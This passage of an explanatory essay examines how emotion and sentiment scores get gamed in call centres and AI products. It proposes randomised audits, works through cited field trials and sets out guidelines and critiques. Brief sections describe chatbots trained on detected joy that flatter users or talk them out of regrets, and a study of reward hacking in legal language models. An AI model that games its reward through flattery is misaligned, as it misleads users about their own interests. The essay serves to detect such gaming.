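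Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal. The method of combining them matters. Take the studio whose version B got the highest smile score without adding to the audience's enjoyment, while people enjoyed version C most. Suppose the studio also asks viewers the next day how much they liked each version and puts the answers on the same scale as the smile scores.

| Version | Smile score | Next-day liking | Average | Lower of the two |
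|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Averaging still selects B, because one huge error outweighs a poor result on the other measure. Ranking the options by the lower of their two scores selects C. But this works only if the measures have different weaknesses. A flattering chatbot reply may raise both a joy score and thumbs-up clicks, so combining them would do little to prevent flattery.

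### Letting people see and contest the score

A detector doesn't have to give a score every time. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) describes software that predicts a speaker's next emotion but can withhold a prediction when its uncertainty is too high. The method's guarantee limits average loss across conversations, but not the error rate among the predictions it makes, so an agent with a bad score couldn't rely on it. The paper also recommends telling people about the monitoring, having a human review important predictions, and recalibrating the software regularly.

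Salaam wants workers to be able to appeal an AI system's decisions to a human. An appeal is only useful if the agent knows the score and roughly how the software calculated it. That knowledge also makes the score easier to game, but secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, since agents like Chasity Miller guess which words count. A company that doesn't tie pay to the score can be much more open about it.

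Switching the score off is harder for employees than for customers. An agent may worry that her manager will think she has something to hide, so she can choose freely only if the manager can't see who has switched it off.

### An audit for a call centre

Suppose a call centre has 60 teams that handle the same kinds of calls. It scores the sentiment of every call, and for six months it pays 30 randomly chosen teams a bonus that depends on the scores. The other 30 get a fixed bonus of the same average size, so extra money can't explain a difference between the groups. The call centre counts each call towards the team that first received it, which stops teams from improving their results by transferring angry customers.

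A week after the call, an outside firm asks a random sample of customers to rate the service. Reviewers check the customer's account to see whether the problem was resolved, without knowing which team took the call. Nobody's pay depends on these results. The numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Fixed bonus | Sentiment bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score (0–100) | 61 | 69 | +8 |
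| Customers' rating a week later (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Repeat calls about the same problem within a week | 19.8% | 20.0% | +0.2 points |
| Problems resolved | 76% | 76% | 0 |

Sentiment rose by 8 points, but customers rated the service no higher, called back just as often and had no more of their problems solved. The bonus most likely drew out more positive expressions without making customers feel better.

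That conclusion requires enough teams. If repeat-call rates vary between teams with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the margin of error with 60 teams is about 1 point either way. With eight teams it would be about 3.5 points, so the company could easily miss a real fall from 20% to 17%.

The company can also work out how much improvement a real 8-point rise should have brought. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal language models, calculates

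gap = gain in score − α × gain in outcome

where α is the number of score points that went with each point of the outcome before optimization had much effect. Suppose that before the bonus, teams with 1 percentage point fewer repeat calls typically scored 2 points higher on sentiment, so α is 2. The gap is then 8 − 2 × (−0.2) = 8.4. If repeat calls had fallen by 4 points, it would have been zero.

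*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window, and treats a drift towards zero as a warning. This check would miss some gaming, because the correlation stays the same if every agent adds "wonderful" and gains 8 points on every call. It can also raise a false alarm, because in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case the correlation fades while the goal keeps rising. Comparing the gains avoids both problems.

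To find out how the agents raised the score, the company could have people listen to calls from both groups without knowing which group each call came from. If the listeners hear no extra warmth in the calls of agents with the sentiment bonus, the detector is probably mistaking something else for warmth. If they do hear it, the agents really sound warmer but apparently don't serve their customers any better.

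### Two real trials

In *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers* (2016), Gallen, Gallen and colleagues ran an experiment much like this audit, but without an emotion score. They hired students to phone past donors to an American charity and randomly assigned them a flat wage or a commission on pledges. Callers on commission got almost 50% more in pledges per call. Actual donations per call did not reliably rise, and excluding unusually large gifts, they were 17% lower.

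Recordings helped explain this. Callers on commission broke the rules about twice as often, for example by pressing reluctant people to accept a pledge card. The habit also spread, with callers asking the wrong person in a household for money 60% more often when their colleagues worked on commission. Because of this spread, the call-centre audit assigns whole teams, preferably ones that sit apart.

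Only 30 students took part. Of those offered the flat wage, 80% took the job, compared with 67% of those offered commission, so some of the difference may reflect who chose to work. A company running the audit should include the results of agents who quit partway through wherever it can.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied prizes for teachers based on pupils' government exam results in 50 of 100 Kenyan primary schools. Scores on those exams rose, but pupils did not do significantly better on separate exams not tied to the prizes. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions but came to school no more often. Their behaviour changed more in the second year, once they had learned how the scheme worked, so a six-month audit could end before agents have found the best ways to game the measure.

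### What the audit would miss

Both groups of teams know that software is scoring them. If the monitoring itself exhausts agents, it will exhaust them in both groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal it. Measuring that effect would take a third group whose calls aren't scored, along with figures on resignations.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba in which 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Customers' ratings rose on average, but among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. A sentiment bonus could hurt agents with a particular accent even if the overall result doesn't change.

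The audit also does not measure what customers felt during the call. A friendlier voice may have made a ten-minute call more pleasant without affecting a rating given a week later.

### Customers' own ratings are proxies too

The usual way to check an emotion score is to ask people how they feel, but the results can also change when people's feelings haven't. ICMI's *Expert's Angle* warns that customer service agents who earn bonuses for good survey results may invite only happy customers to respond.

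Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers are satisfied. If 15% of each group respond, 60% of the answers will be positive. Now suppose the agents encourage only the satisfied customers to respond, which raises the response rate to 25% in that group and lowers it to 5% among the others. Then 150 of 170 answers, or 88%, will be positive, even though no customer's opinion has changed.

People also misreport their own behaviour. In the Kenyan schools, 75% of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between these schools and others.

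A survey is more reliable when someone with no stake in the answer decides whom to ask. Sending it later also helps, because the customer no longer has a friendly agent on the line to be polite to and may know by then whether the refund arrived. But fewer people answer a late survey, and they remember less. Counting repeat calls misses customers who give up and don't call again, which is a reason to check the account as well.

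Ratings can also rise without better outcomes even when no one is gaming them. In the Alibaba trial, customers rated agents with the assistant 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale, but the share who returned with the same problem within three days did not measurably change. Agents answered faster, so customers may have had a better experience without getting more help. Ni and colleagues advise managers to measure both.

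Sometimes the measures improve together. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports on a chatbot for people with overdue loans. The best new version scored 40 percentage points higher than the control on a measure of customer opinion. The share of customers who managed without a human and the share who came back also improved slightly, which makes it much less likely that the chatbot had only learned to sound nice.

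### The same test for advertisements, cars and chatbots

An advertiser can test whether the cut of an ad that draws the most smiles from viewers also sells more. It first pairs regions with similar past sales. One region in each pair, chosen at random, gets that cut, and the other region gets the cut the editors would have chosen without the smile data. If the cut with the most smiles doesn't sell more, the extra smiles didn't help the advertiser.

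A haulage firm can reward half of its drivers for setting off few drowsiness alerts, then compare lane-keeping and crashes between the two groups. Crashes alone would rarely show whether the reward made driving safer. In a fleet of 1,000 lorries with 50 crashes a year, crashes in the rewarded group would have to fall by about 50% before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

A chatbot company can train one version on users' detected joy and another without it, assign users at random, and contact a sample of both groups weeks later. Since a chatbot can talk people out of their regrets, the company should ask about events as well as opinions, such as whether the woman with the inheritance dispute is on speaking terms with her sister. Anderson and colleagues point out that current training mostly ignores effects on people outside the conversation, such as the sister.

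### What published guidelines ask

The Hume Initiative says that emotion detection should serve only objectives aligned with well-being. It allows developers to optimize for an emotional signal, such as more laughter or less anger, but says they should choose that goal deliberately, based on measurements of well-being, rather than let an algorithm discover it as a way to sell more.

The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* recommends checking a product's effect on well-being with randomised tests before release, several complementary measures, and questions about people's emotions days or weeks after use. It ranks user satisfaction among the weaker measures, since smokers may be satisfied with tobacco. It also recommends that developers preserve the variety of people's emotions, because people don't benefit from smiling through a horror film, for example. The required tracking increases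 with a product's risk and number of users, up to at least four measures in 10,000 randomly chosen users a day, with public results.

These rules are demanding, but the initiative is not fully independent. Hume AI's chief executive is a member, according to AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*.

The engineering association IEEE (2026) approved a more independent guideline, IEEE 7014.1, on 12 February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or similar partner. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the standard's 29 recommendations, which include avoiding manipulation, sycophancy and engagement tricks, and designing for well-being instead of time spent in the app. The standard is voluntary, though regulators and courts could cite it as a description of good practice.

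### Reform or abandon?

All these safeguards rest on the assumption that a company should have an emotion score. Nazanin Andalibi disagrees when the company is an employer judging workers or applicants. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), she argues that the technology often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. For example, vendors promise happier staff, but some workers in her survey expected that performing emotions for the software would wear them out.

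She also cites interviews with 14 American job seekers who had been assessed by emotion detection software when applying for jobs. They worried, for example, that the software would expect women to smile more. The only thing they liked was being able to record their answers remotely at a convenient time, which doesn't require emotion detection.

Most of the safeguards protect the score's accuracy, so they only partly answer Andalibi's objection. A worker who doesn't want her employer to analyse her feelings gains little from a more accurate analysis. Keeping the score out of pay decisions would reduce the pressure on her to perform emotions, but only if she believed her employer's promise to do so.

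Supporters of reform point to other uses. McStay (2025), who chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1, argues in *Emulated Empathy* that AI that responds to emotions could make products easier to use and more accessible. McStay wants voluntary standards backed by regulation to control the risks. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* mentions apps that improve mental health. Andalibi doubts such claims in healthcare too, because patients could lose influence over decisions about their care.

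The case for safety uses is stronger, at least when a system helps people without evaluating them. A car that prepares to brake earlier when its driver looks away doesn't need to report her. But much of Andalibi's criticism would apply if an employer used the car's camera to decide her bonus.

Alan Cowen of Hume AI has argued that blanket bans could stop researchers from finding out whether emotional AI helps or harms people, according to the podcast network TWiT. A workplace ban still lets researchers study volunteers elsewhere. But his concern does apply to the call-centre audit, because an EU employer could not legally run it with a detector that infers emotions from agents' voices.

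The audit also gives employers a reason to drop the score. A call centre that can measure whether it solved customers' problems could pay agents for that instead. That measure would then become a target, and agents might close cases too early, so the company would still need another measure that nobody is paid to raise.
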